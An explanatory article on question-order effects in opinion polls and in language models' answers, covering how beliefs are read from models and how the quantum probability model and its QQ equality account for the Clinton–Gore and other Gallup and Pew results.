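# Question-order effects in language models' stated beliefs, and whether quantum probability explains them

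## What are question-order effects, and how is a belief read from a language model?

A question-order effect occurs when swapping the order of two questions changes the answers. People show such effects in opinion polls, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, show them in conversation. Some psychologists model the human effects with quantum probability, the rules physicists developed to calculate chances in quantum mechanics. This approach borrows only the mathematics and doesn't require brains or computer chips to use quantum physics.

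Researchers on question-order effects often cite a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997. Half of the 1,002 respondents were asked "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, his vice president. The other half were asked about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes for Clinton when asked about him first, and 57% when asked about him second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Gore's lead over Clinton was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

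Neither half of the sample reveals the order effect on its own. Gore led by 10 points among people asked about Clinton first and by 11 points among people asked about Gore first, so a pollster who used a single order would have published a lead of about 10 points. Pollsters give the two orders to two random halves of the sample because nobody can answer the Gore question first and then answer it second with a fresh mind. *Writing Survey Questions*, Pew Research Center's guide to questionnaire design, explains that random assignment lets pollsters treat two such groups as essentially identical. Pew makes this point about two wordings of a question, but it also applies to two orders. Chance will still produce some difference between the halves, but with about 500 people in each, the standard error of the difference between two shares of this size is roughly 3 percentage points, so shifts of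 7 and 8 points are unlikely to be luck.

Pew Research Center distinguishes assimilation, where the order of two questions makes their answers more alike (as with Clinton and Gore), from contrast, where it makes them differ more. An October 2003 poll found a contrast effect. Legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples were favoured by 45% of respondents when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% when it did not. The order hardly affected answers to the marriage question, so an order effect can change one answer without much changing the other.

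### What fixed beliefs would predict

To see exactly what is odd about the Gallup result, suppose that 100 people each have a settled yes or no about both politicians. The counts below are invented, but the yes totals for Clinton and Gore match the shares each received when pollsters asked about him first.

| | Gore: yes | Gore: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinton: yes** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Clinton: no** | 23 | 27 | 50 |
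| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

A joint probability is the chance that a randomly picked person has a particular pair of answers. For yes to both it is 45/100, or 0.45. A marginal probability ignores one of the questions; for yes to Gore it is 0.68, from the bottom row. A conditional probability looks only at people who gave a certain answer to the other question. Of the 50 who say yes to Clinton, 45 also say yes to Gore, so P(Gore | Clinton), which one reads as "the probability of Gore given Clinton", is 0.90. In the other direction the same 45 people are part of a larger group of 68, and P(Clinton | Gore) is about 0.66. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

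P(Clinton | Gore) = P(Gore | Clinton) × P(Clinton) / P(Gore) = 0.90 × 0.50 / 0.68 ≈ 0.66

Bayesian updating means using this rule to revise a belief when evidence comes in. The probability before the evidence is the prior (here 0.50), and the probability after it is the posterior (0.66).

The law of total probability rebuilds a marginal from its parts. Everyone who says yes to Gore said either yes or no to Clinton, so

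P(Gore) = P(Clinton) × P(Gore | Clinton) + P(not Clinton) × P(Gore | not Clinton) = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.68

If an interviewer asks these 100 people about Clinton first, 50 say yes, and 45 of those then say yes to Gore. If the interviewer asks about Gore first, 68 say yes, and 45 of those then say yes to Clinton. The top left cell contains 45 people either way, because each person belongs to the same cell in both orders. The same is true of the other three cells, and so of every total. Wang and Busemeyer argue in terms of sets that the people who say yes to A and to B are the same people who say yes to B and to A, so a classical joint probability cannot depend on the order. The table also stays the same if a respondent is uncertain and would say yes to Gore, for example, seven times out of ten, provided that this probability is the same whatever the interviewer asked beforehand.

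If answering the Clinton question had changed nothing, 68% of people would still have said yes to Gore afterward, but only 60% did. The marginal order effect is the share of yes answers when a question comes second minus the share when it comes first. It was −8 percentage points for Gore and +7 for Clinton. Answering the first question must therefore have changed the belief itself or the way people turned it into a yes or a no.

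This rules out only a single table that describes both halves of the poll. Each half, taken by itself, is an ordinary table of counts and obeys every rule above.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, called the context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the context. These steps repeat until the procedure picks a token that marks the end.

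Suppose a user asks such a model about Clinton, gets the answer "Yes", and then asks about Gore. The input for the Gore answer is the Clinton question, the model's "Yes" and the Gore question, in that order. If the user had asked about Gore first, the input would have been the Gore question alone. The model is a fixed function, and nothing in its design forces it to give the same output for these two different inputs. The existence of order effects in language models therefore needs no unusual explanation, and their absence would be harder to explain, but their size and pattern could be informative.

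To study that, a researcher needs a number for what the model "believes". The three common ways of getting one, called readouts, do not all measure the same thing.

A researcher can read **next-token probabilities** by stopping the model where the answer is due and looking up the probabilities of the tokens for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, researchers usually rescale the two so that they sum to one, which gives "yes" 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This measures how likely the model is to produce "yes" rather than "no" at that point in that text. The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides. It suits answers that fit in one token, because longer answers take more computation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that building a distribution over 300 airport codes this way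 takes 300 to 900 passes through the model.

Treating the 0.75 as if 75 out of 100 respondents had said yes is an assumption about measurement, as Kang (2026) points out in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Two probabilities that sum to one may still carry almost no information beyond which answer has the higher probability.

A researcher can estimate a model's belief from **the frequency of sampled answers** by asking the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting how often the model gives each answer. Sun and Zhang (2025) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that on average this gives the same result as the token probabilities. Given the text the model wrote before its answer, the chance that it picks an option is that option's rescaled token probability. Averaging this chance over all the texts the model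 might have written gives the option's long-run share of the answers. The proof requires sampling to follow the model's probabilities exactly, which means no filter on the vocabulary and a temperature of 1 (temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw). At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so with two options, a rise in one option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.49 does not.

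Counting also requires many runs. Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model, choose between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. They estimate that counting choices would take about 24 times as many runs to match the accuracy of token probabilities. The number of runs matters for order effects because each effect is a difference between two shares. With 100 samples in each order and a true share near 0.75, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a shift as large as Gore's could easily be mistaken for noise.

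A researcher can ask a model to state its belief as a number, with a question such as "What is the probability that ...?" The model writes the number as text, and it may not match the probabilities from which the model draws its other words. When Sun and Zhang asked for the chance of buying each brand, the stated probability for Pampers stayed between about 0.42 and 0.49 at every price. When the model chose a brand, however, it almost always chose Pampers at prices below the rival's, and its choices of Pampers fell overall at prices above the rival's. *Don't Ask* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that stated confidence clusters in narrow, high ranges and agrees only weakly to moderately with token probabilities.

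Stated numbers can still be informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in medicine, a social deduction game and social science forecasting. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict the whole set of responses. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and a directly stated probability was a relatively good measure of the hidden number. For weaker models, the hidden number predicted responses less well, and the stated probability was a poorer measure of it. These results probably conflict less with the diaper study than they seem to, because GPT-4o had to forecast its own choice there, whereas Smolin and Wilder's models estimated facts about a patient, a player or an experiment.

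The way to read a belief sometimes depends on the kind of model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so the first token after the question is not yet the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore used token probabilities for models without such reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it. The answer format can also affect the result. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word reply, which makes the token probabilities easy to find, GPT-4o's choices were more sensitive to price than when it replied in free text. A researcher comparing two question orders therefore has to use the same readout and answer format for both, or the comparison mixes the effect of order with the effect of changing the measurement.

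### Separate calls, one conversation, and new evidence

Programs send text to commercial models in single requests, known as calls. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide, so the model cannot see earlier messages unless the caller includes them. Anthropic also tells developers to send the whole conversation with every call, and says they may write the model's earlier replies themselves.

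A researcher can ask a model about Clinton and Gore in separate calls or in one conversation. In separate calls, the model sees each question without the other, so the order of the calls makes no difference and no order effect can appear. One could still multiply the two results, 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34, and call that the joint probability of two yeses, but as Kang notes, this assumes that neither answer depends on the other. To measure an order effect, the researcher has to ask both questions in one conversation, with the first answer in the context when the model gets the second question, and then repeat this in reverse order from an empty context.

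A language model has no memory of earlier calls, so a researcher can ask the same model the questions in both orders, without having to split a sample of respondents as pollsters do. The researcher can also write in a "No" where the model would nearly always have said "Yes", and see how it answers the next question.

Question order differs from evidence order, because in studies of evidence the person or model learns something new between one judgment and the next. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives the example of wet ground and umbrellas, which suggest rain until one hears of a water-splashing festival nearby. Its experiments asked each model for a probability before and after a new sentence of this kind, in separate calls. In all 15 setups the stated number moved on average in the direction it should, by 16 to 29 points. Such a change is ordinary updating, whereas an evidence-order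 effect arises when the same facts lead to different conclusions depending on which came first. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes an experiment by Yearsley and Trueblood in which people gave a candidate a better chance of the nomination if they learned of a primary win after a loss than if they learned of the loss last. This violates Bayes' rule when the facts and their meaning are the same, because the posterior depends on the whole set of facts, not their order.

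In a question-order experiment, the respondent learns no new facts between the first question and the second. The first question adds only a reminder of its topic and the respondent's own answer. If the first question is about Clinton and the second is about Gore, it is hard to see why the respondent's own opinion of Clinton should give them new information about Gore.

Quantum probability is one way to explain how such an answer could change the next one, but order effects alone are weak evidence for it. Wang and Busemeyer grant that a sceptic would find it a leap to bring in quantum theory just because human judgments depend on order, and they accept that the case needs a numerical prediction that could turn out false. A classical theory can always fit any poll after the fact by using a separate table of answer probabilities for each question order. To do better, the quantum account has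 to rule out some pairs of tables in advance, and the answers that people or models give then have to match the pairs it allows. The question is whether it predicts the form of these inconsistencies in that sense or only names them.

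## How does quantum probability make the order of questions matter?

In a classical account, answering a question is like looking up an entry in a table, which leaves the table unchanged. The projective quantum model, which Wang and Busemeyer applied to the Clinton–Gore poll, represents a belief as an arrow. Answering a question turns the arrow, so the next question starts from a different direction. The mathematics is mostly school geometry, such as right angles, lengths and Pythagoras' theorem.

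### From an arrow to a probability

You can draw the model for a single question with a horizontal axis for "yes, Clinton is honest" and a vertical axis for "no". A respondent's belief is an arrow of length 1, called a unit vector, that starts where the axes cross. In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the arrow reaches 0.8367 along the yes axis and 0.5477 along the no axis. These coordinates are called amplitudes, and they are not yet probabilities.

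The probability of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis, which is the shadow marked off by a perpendicular from the arrow's tip to that axis. Here it is 0.8367² = 0.70, and the no axis gives 0.5477² = 0.30. By Pythagoras, the two squares add up to the squared length of the arrow, which is 1, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, explain that the axes have to be at right angles because, when someone is certain of a yes, the arrow lies along the yes axis and should have no projection onto the no axis.

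A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin, and an axis is the simplest kind. A drawing on paper has only two dimensions, but the model can have any number. With more dimensions, a "yes" may be represented by a whole plane, which covers several states of mind that lead to the same answer.

After the respondent answers, the projection is stretched back to length 1 and becomes the new belief. In the example, the arrow after a yes to Clinton is (1, 0). Classical conditioning similarly drops the people who said no and rescales the rest to 100%. The two procedures give different results only when the next question has different axes from the first.

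### Two politicians on one sheet

The Gore question has its own pair of axes through the same origin. In the example, they are at 45 degrees to Clinton's, so "yes" to Gore lies halfway between "yes" and "no" to Clinton. The belief arrow stays where it was, about 33 degrees from Clinton's "yes" axis and therefore about 12 degrees from Gore's. Its coordinates on the Gore axes are 0.9789 and −0.2043, where the minus sign means that the arrow leans away from the "no" end. Squaring them gives probabilities of 0.96 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no".

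If the interviewer asks about Clinton first, the respondent says yes with probability 0.70, which swings the arrow onto Clinton's yes axis, or no with probability 0.30, which swings it onto the no axis. Both axes are 45 degrees from Gore's yes axis, so in either case the arrow's shadow there has length 0.7071, and the probability of a yes to Gore is 0.7071² = 0.50. The total probability of a yes to Gore is therefore 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50. If the interviewer asks about Gore first, the total probability of a yes to Clinton is 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50.

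| Probability of yes | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinton** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Gore** | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Wang and Busemeyer designed these numbers to show how changing the order of questions can close a gap. Gore leads Clinton by 26 points when each is asked about first, but they tie when each is asked about second. This resembles the real poll, where Gore's lead shrank from 18 points to 3. But in the example both yes shares fall when the question comes second, whereas Clinton's actual share rose by 7 points.

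No choice of angle makes the two-dimensional model fit the Gallup poll. Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, shows that the model limits the probability of a yes to the second question. Let p be the probability of a yes to the first question and r the squared cosine of the angle between the two yes axes. The probability of a yes to the second question is then p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r). This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it must lie between them. Among the Gallup respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions, 53.5% of those who heard the Clinton question first said yes to it. The model would therefore put the share of that group who said yes to the Gore question between 46.5% and 53.5%, but it was 66.7%. A model of the real poll needs more dimensions, and Wang and Busemeyer offer the two-dimensional one only as a simplification.

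### Undecided, or only unknown to the pollster

An arrow that points between the axes is a superposition, which Pothos and Busemeyer describe as a state of mind that is neither yes nor no until the person has to answer the question. The 0.70 could also describe what physicists call a mixed state, in which 70 people in 100 have already decided in Clinton's favour and the pollster doesn't know which 70. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with lost marbles. In classical physics the marbles have a definite location even if their owner doesn't know it, but in quantum physics they may not have one.

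Both readings give 70% yes on the Clinton question, but they give different results on the Gore question. If 70 people have arrows on Clinton's yes axis and 30 have arrows on the no axis, every arrow is 45 degrees from Gore's yes axis, and 50% of the people will say yes to Gore. If all 100 have the arrow from the example, 96% will say yes. Brody makes the general point that only questions with axes tilted in this way can distinguish superpositions from mixtures.

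Asking about Clinton turns the superposition into the mixture, even if the interviewer ignores the answer. *A quantum model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2026) measures an order effect by comparing a question asked first with the same question asked after another whose answer is ignored. In this example, Gore's probability falls from 0.96 in the superposition to 0.50 in the mixture.

### Where the missing 0.46 comes from

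The law of total probability adds the two routes to a yes for Gore, 0.35 through "yes" to Clinton and 0.15 through "no", for a total of 0.50. The model gives 0.96 when the Gore question comes first. The difference of 0.46 is the interference term.

Write P_A for the operation that projects an arrow onto "yes" to question A, P_notA for the projection onto "no", and P_B for the projection onto "yes" to question B. (P followed by brackets still means a probability.) The belief S is the sum of its projections onto yes and no, just as one can reach any point on a sheet of paper by a horizontal step and a vertical one:

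S = P_A S + P_notA S

Projecting both sides onto "yes" to B gives

P_B S = P_B P_A S + P_B P_notA S

Each product works from right to left. P_B P_A S is what remains of the belief after a projection onto "yes" to A and then onto "yes" to B. The probability of B when it comes first is the squared length of the left-hand side, and squaring a sum produces a cross term, as in (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab:

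‖P_B S‖² = ‖P_B P_A S‖² + ‖P_B P_notA S‖² + 2 Re⟨P_B P_A S, P_B P_notA S⟩

The first two terms on the right are the probabilities of the two routes. Their sum is the total probability of B after A, so the third term is the interference term. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for two ordinary arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. "Re" means the real part, which is needed because quantum theory allows coordinates to be complex numbers, which have a direction, called a phase, as well as a size.

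In the example, the route through "yes" to Clinton leaves an arrow of length 0.8367 × 0.7071 = 0.5916 on Gore's yes axis, and the route through "no" leaves one of 0.5477 × 0.7071 = 0.3873. Their squares are 0.35 and 0.15. The cross term is 2 × 0.5916 × 0.3873 = 0.46, and the three add up to 0.96. If the interviewer asks about Clinton first, the answer settles which route the belief has taken, so the model squares each arrow before adding and there is no cross term.

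The term is positive here because both arrows point toward "yes" to Gore and reinforce each other. Along the "no" axis they are −0.5916 and 0.3873, so they partly cancel: 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.46 = 0.04. The terms for yes and no must always be equal and opposite, because the probabilities add up to 1 in both orders. A positive interference term means that a question gets more yeses when it comes first, so it is a negative marginal order effect. In the Gallup poll the term was +0.08 for Gore and −0.07 for Clinton. (Wang and Busemeyer's own symbol, C, has the opposite sign and stands for the marginal order effect.)

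### When the order makes no difference

The quantum model contains the classical table as a special case. The invented table of 100 people with settled opinions has four cells (yes to both, to Clinton only, to Gore only, to neither). Each cell gets its own axis, at right angles to the others, and its coordinate is the square root of its share, which gives 0.671, 0.224, 0.480 and 0.520. A "yes" to Clinton keeps the first two coordinates and sets the others to zero. A "yes" to Gore keeps the first and third.

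Two yeses leave only the first coordinate, whichever question comes first, so their probability is the square of that coordinate, 0.45. The two ways to reach a yes for Gore end on the first and third axes, which are at right angles. The cosine of a right angle is zero, so the cross term is zero and the law of total probability holds, with 0.45 + 0.23 = 0.68. Projections that give the same result in either order are said to commute. The projections in the 45-degree example do not commute, and the probability of two yeses is 0.35 if Clinton comes first and 0.48 if Gore does.

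Wang and Busemeyer suggest that two questions are likely to be non-commuting when the pair is new or unusual and people have to construct an answer on the spot. With practice, people may learn to think about both topics together, and the order should then stop mattering. Pothos and Busemeyer add that a modeller has to decide in advance whether two questions commute. A modeller who calls the questions non-commuting only after seeing an order effect has not predicted it.

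When questions don't commute, the model also allows a respondent to reverse an earlier answer. Suppose a respondent in the example says yes to Clinton, answers the Gore question, and then hears the Clinton question again. The arrow now lies on one of Gore's axes, so the respondent has a 50% chance of switching to no. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that projective questions rule out such reversals only if they commute. This is a drawback, because in a short interview most people would presumably repeat their first answer.

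### The similarity index θ

Wang and Busemeyer rewrite the interference term using quantities that a poll can supply, plus one new number, θ:

marginal order effect on B = 2 × P(yes to A, then yes to B) − 2 × θ × √(P(A) × P(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the shares of yes answers to A and B when each question comes first. θ is the real part of the inner product of two arrows of length 1, the belief after a yes to A and the belief after a yes to B. It is 1 if the arrows coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the flat example, θ is the cosine of 45 degrees, 0.7071, and the formula gives the correct effect on Gore: 2 × 0.35 − 2 × 0.7071 × √(0.70 × 0.96) ≈ −0.46.

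For the poll, Wang and Busemeyer calculate θ from the measured shares. They get 0.842 from the order effect on Gore and 0.840 from the one on Clinton. A single θ can lower one share and raise the other because the first part of the formula differs between the orders. Among respondents who gave definite answers, 49% said yes to both when Clinton came first and 56% when Gore did. With these figures, any θ above 0.77 lowers Gore's share when he comes second, and any θ below 0.88 raises Clinton's when he does.

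They interpret the high value as a sign that the public saw the two men as similar. That is plausible for a president and his vice president, but θ is calculated from the order effects, so it can't independently explain them. In more than two dimensions, θ also depends on what respondents believed beforehand, not only on the questions. Separate ratings of how similar people find the two politicians would better test this interpretation.

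### Why one interference term proves little

An inner product can never exceed the product of the two lengths. The interference term therefore has a limit, twice the square root of the product of the two route probabilities, and one can write it as

interference term = 2 × √(P(yes to A, then yes to B) × P(no to A, then yes to B)) × cos φ

In the example, the limit is 2 × √(0.35 × 0.15) = 0.46. The term reaches this limit because both arrows lie on the same axis and point the same way, so φ is zero. If the coordinates are complex numbers, φ can take other values. Changing the phase of the "no" coordinate for Clinton doesn't change its size, so when the Clinton question comes first, 70% still say yes to Clinton and 50% then say yes to Gore. The phase change affects only the result for Gore when that question comes first.

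| Angle φ | Interference term | Yes to Gore, asked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | +0.46 | 0.96 |
| 60° | +0.23 | 0.73 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| 180° | −0.46 | 0.04 |

The model can reproduce any polled share for Gore between 4% and 96% with a suitable choice of angle. In the 90-degree row, the interference term for Gore is zero, but the questions still don't commute. Clinton's share falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when he comes second, and the probability of two yeses is 0.35 in one order and 0.25 in the other. *Contextual Measurement Model and Quantum Theory* (2023) accordingly treats a zero term as necessary but not sufficient for a classical description.

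*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014) fits an angle in this way to a well-known experiment about a holiday in Hawaii. Of the students who imagined having passed an exam, 54% would buy the trip, as would 57% of those who imagined having failed, but only 32% of those who didn't yet know the result. If passing and failing are equally likely, then by the law of total probability the share in the last group should be about 55%. The shortfall of 23 points corresponds to an angle of 114 degrees. But even with the limit applied to the "no" answers as well, some angle would fit any share from about 11% to 100%. Blutner and beim Graben favour the quantum approach but concede that "descriptions are not yet explanations".

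The limit does exclude some results. Khrennikov (2007), in *Quantum-like model of cognitive decision making and information processing*, divides the measured interference term by its limit to find the value cos φ would need. For an experiment in which people decided whether to repeat a gamble, the values were −0.44 for playing and 0.79 for declining, so an angle exists for each. No angle fits the results of a prisoner's dilemma experiment, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does. Only 3% cooperated when they knew that the other player had competed, and 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but 37% did when they knew neither. If players thought both moves equally likely, cos φ would have to be 3.98, and no cosine exceeds 1. Whatever players expected, the formula gives at most 3% + 16% = 19% cooperation, which is below the observed 37%.

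This is a failure of the simple projective model. Khrennikov responds by replacing the cosine with a hyperbolic cosine, which has no upper limit, and acknowledges that this goes beyond conventional quantum mechanics. Generalised measurements, which relax the projection rule, can also exceed the limit, according to *Quantum model for psychological measurements* (2014). Either repair may prove useful, but a theory that uses a cosine for data inside the limit and another function for data outside it no longer rules out any result. As *A model of quantum-like decision-making with applications to psychology and cognitive science* (2007) points out, every violation of the law of total probability yields some kind of interference term, whether or not it has anything to do with quantum physics.

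A serious test therefore has to link several measurements. Asking two yes-or-no questions in both orders yields six independent numbers, three from each order, because the shares of the four answer pairs add up to 1. In the two-dimensional model, all six follow from three numbers: the share of yes to each question when it comes first, and the angle between the two yes axes. This is why the Gallup poll could rule that model out.

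Wang and Busemeyer propose a further test with a third question. In two dimensions, if the yes axes of A and B are 45 degrees apart and those of B and C are 20 degrees apart, then those of A and C must be either 25 or 65 degrees apart, so one can predict the order effects between A and C before asking anyone. Extra dimensions loosen these constraints, but θ must still be the same whichever question comes first. Wang and Busemeyer derive the QQ equality from this requirement. It holds in any number of dimensions and has no adjustable angle.

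## What does the quantum model predict, and has it held for people?

The QQ (quantum question) equality concerns respondents who say yes to one question and no to the other. In the Clinton–Gore poll, these are the people who trust only one of the two men. Under the projective quantum model, the order of the questions can change how many people trust only Clinton and how many trust only Gore, but not the total of the two.

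### Deriving the equality

Call the two questions A and B. The formula with the similarity index θ gives a marginal order effect for each:

effect on B = 2 × P(yes to A, then yes to B) − 2 × θ × √(P(A) × P(B))

effect on A = 2 × P(yes to B, then yes to A) − 2 × θ × √(P(A) × P(B))

The last term is identical in both lines, because θ stays the same when the two arrows trade places. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes θ:

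effect on B − effect on A = 2 × P(yes to A, then yes to B) − 2 × P(yes to B, then yes to A)

In the two-dimensional example, the order effect was −0.46 for Gore and −0.20 for Clinton. The probability of answering yes to both questions was 0.35 with Clinton first and 0.48 with Gore first. The difference between the two effects, −0.46 − (−0.20) = −0.26, equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, 2 × (0.35 − 0.48) = −0.26.

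One can also write out each order effect as a difference between shares of the four answer pairs. This gives a second equation, which is plain bookkeeping and holds for any two tables of answers:

effect on B − effect on A = 2 × P(yes to A, then yes to B) − 2 × P(yes to B, then yes to A) + q

Here q is the QQ imbalance, the share of disagreeing answers when A comes first minus the share when B comes first. Both equations can be true only if q is zero, a condition called the QQ equality.

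Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* points out that the original derivation is long and leaves it unclear which feature of quantum theory produces the result. A shorter route is to multiply out the projections. When A comes first, the operation for "both answers agree" is P_A P_B P_A + P_notA P_notB P_notA. Replace each "not" with I minus the projection onto "yes", where I is the operation that leaves an arrow alone. Since projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once, the sum simplifies to

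I − P_A − P_B + P_A P_B + P_B P_A

Swapping A and B doesn't change this expression, so the answers agree equally often in both orders, and therefore also disagree equally often. The expression doesn't depend on the respondent's belief, so the equality holds for every belief and for any group of people with different beliefs.

The shorter derivation also shows that the equality requires "no" to cover everything that "yes" does not, so a third answer such as "don't know" breaks the argument. According to the Vanderbilt page, the equality is very unlikely to extend to more than two questions or more than two answers. Wang and Busemeyer also require that nothing except answering the first question changes the respondent's state of mind before the second question.

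A researcher who tests the equality has no angle, number of dimensions or similarity index to adjust. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a favourable review from 2026, emphasises that the model therefore has no free parameter that could be adjusted to explain a failed test. But the prediction is narrow, because a poll that asks the questions in both orders yields six independent numbers, and the equality fixes only one of them once the other five are known. The test is also uninformative when order has no effect, because the two tables are then the same and q is zero under any theory.

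### From one poll to seventy

Wang and Busemeyer give the share of each answer pair in the Clinton–Gore poll, from which one can recover the number of people.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 | 243 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 20 | 11 |
| Yes to Gore only | 79 | 86 |
| No to both | 129 | 92 |
| **Total** | 447 | 432 |

When the Clinton question came first, 99 of 447 people (22.15%) trusted only one of the men. When the Gore question came first, 97 of 432 (22.45%) did. The imbalance is −0.3 percentage points, even though the share who trusted both men was 7.3 points higher with Gore first and the share who trusted neither was 7.6 points lower.

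These totals are smaller than the poll's because Wang and Busemeyer counted only people who answered yes or no to both questions. This excluded 62 people from each half of the sample, which originally had 509 people in one half and 494 in the other. As a result, 53.5% of the remaining group said yes to Clinton when he came first, compared with the published 50%. The order effects also change, from +7 to +5.3 points for Clinton and from −8 to −9.5 for Gore. The equality has no version for three answers, so researchers have to make some exclusion like this. But the exclusion could create or hide an imbalance if the order of the questions affects who is undecided. The two halves lost the same number of people, which is mildly reassuring.

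The test is the usual one for a difference between two shares. Dividing q by its standard error, about 2.8 points here, gives a z score, and a score beyond ±1.96 is evidence against the equality at the conventional 5% level. This poll's score is −0.11. Even if the equality were exactly true, samples of this size would give a score this close to zero less than one time in ten, so the match is partly luck. The test could also easily have missed a true imbalance of 4 or 5 points.

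Wang and Busemeyer tested six data sets. The first four are Gallup polls and the last two are their own laboratory experiments. All values in the table except z are in percentage points.

| Question A and question B | Effect on A | Effect on B | Disagree, A first | Disagree, B first | q | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | +5.3 | −9.5 | 22.1 | 22.5 | −0.3 | −0.11 |
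| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? | −6.8 | +2.7 | 40.3 | 40.6 | −0.3 | −0.09 |
| Do many whites dislike blacks, and many blacks whites? | +12.3 | +9.9 | 17.9 | 19.8 | −1.9 | −0.74 |
| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | −12.3 | −12.7 | 34.2 | 19.0 | +15.1 | 5.30 |
| Racial dislike, in the laboratory | +22.7 | +15.4 | 35.3 | 27.8 | +7.6 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women | +6.9 | −5.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 | +4.3 | 0.83 |

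The first three polls are good evidence, because the order effects go in different directions and q stays small. The laboratory experiments add little, because each had fewer than 120 people per order. With samples that small, an imbalance would need to reach 10 to 12 points to count as significant, so even an imbalance of 7.6 points passes the test.

The main evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014). Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and on two laboratory experiments, and they report strong support for it. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup, and the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back. Emmanuel Pothos,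 a psychologist who has often worked with Busemeyer, told Inside Science that it was "a really compelling empirical demonstration".

But many of the seventy surveys asked the same questions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists 26 that asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and another 15 that asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The median data set had 741 people, so a single survey could miss an imbalance of about 6 points. Repeating the same pair helps, because a steady imbalance of a few points would have shown up repeatedly. But it doesn't show that the equality holds for a wide range of questions.

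The result is still impressive because researchers derived the prediction mathematically before anyone looked for the pattern in surveys. Whether it favours quantum theory depends on whether classical models can also satisfy the equality. Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models do not "generally" satisfy it, so particular classical models might. *From quantum semantic states to quantum semantic dynamics*, a 2026 paper on literary meaning, accordingly uses the equality to check one specific model, not as general proof that judgments are non-classical.

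### The baseball exception

Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson were baseball players whom the sport's Hall of Fame had ruled ineligible. In July 1999, Gallup asked whether each should be eligible. Support for each man was 12 to 13 points lower when he came second, but people gave different answers for the two men far more often when Rose came first. Most of that difference comes from people who said Rose should be eligible but Jackson should not. They made up 32% of the sample when Rose came first and 12% when Jackson did.

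Before each question, the interviewer explained why the player was ineligible. Rose faced charges of gambling on baseball games, and Jackson of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Wang and Busemeyer argue that this breaks their condition about the interview. People who heard about Rose first began from a different belief than people who heard about Jackson first, and everyone learned something new between the two questions. θ may then differ between the two orders, in which case it no longer cancels. Innovations Report's *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys* gives the same explanation from Wang. (Inside Science describes the exception as a survey with a third question in between, but the 2013 paper quotes the wording of the background statements, so its account is probably the correct one.)

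This explanation is reasonable and follows from an assumption that the model needs anyway. But Wang and Busemeyer write that the model "predicts" the failure, although the poll had already appeared in a 2002 review of order effects. The explanation also leaves open the size and direction of the imbalance. When Wang and Busemeyer force the model to fit the poll, it produces a drop of about 8 points for each man, which is the right pattern but too small. An interviewer could check the explanation by reading out both background statements before the first question. If the explanation is right, the imbalance should disappear, though the order effects might remain.

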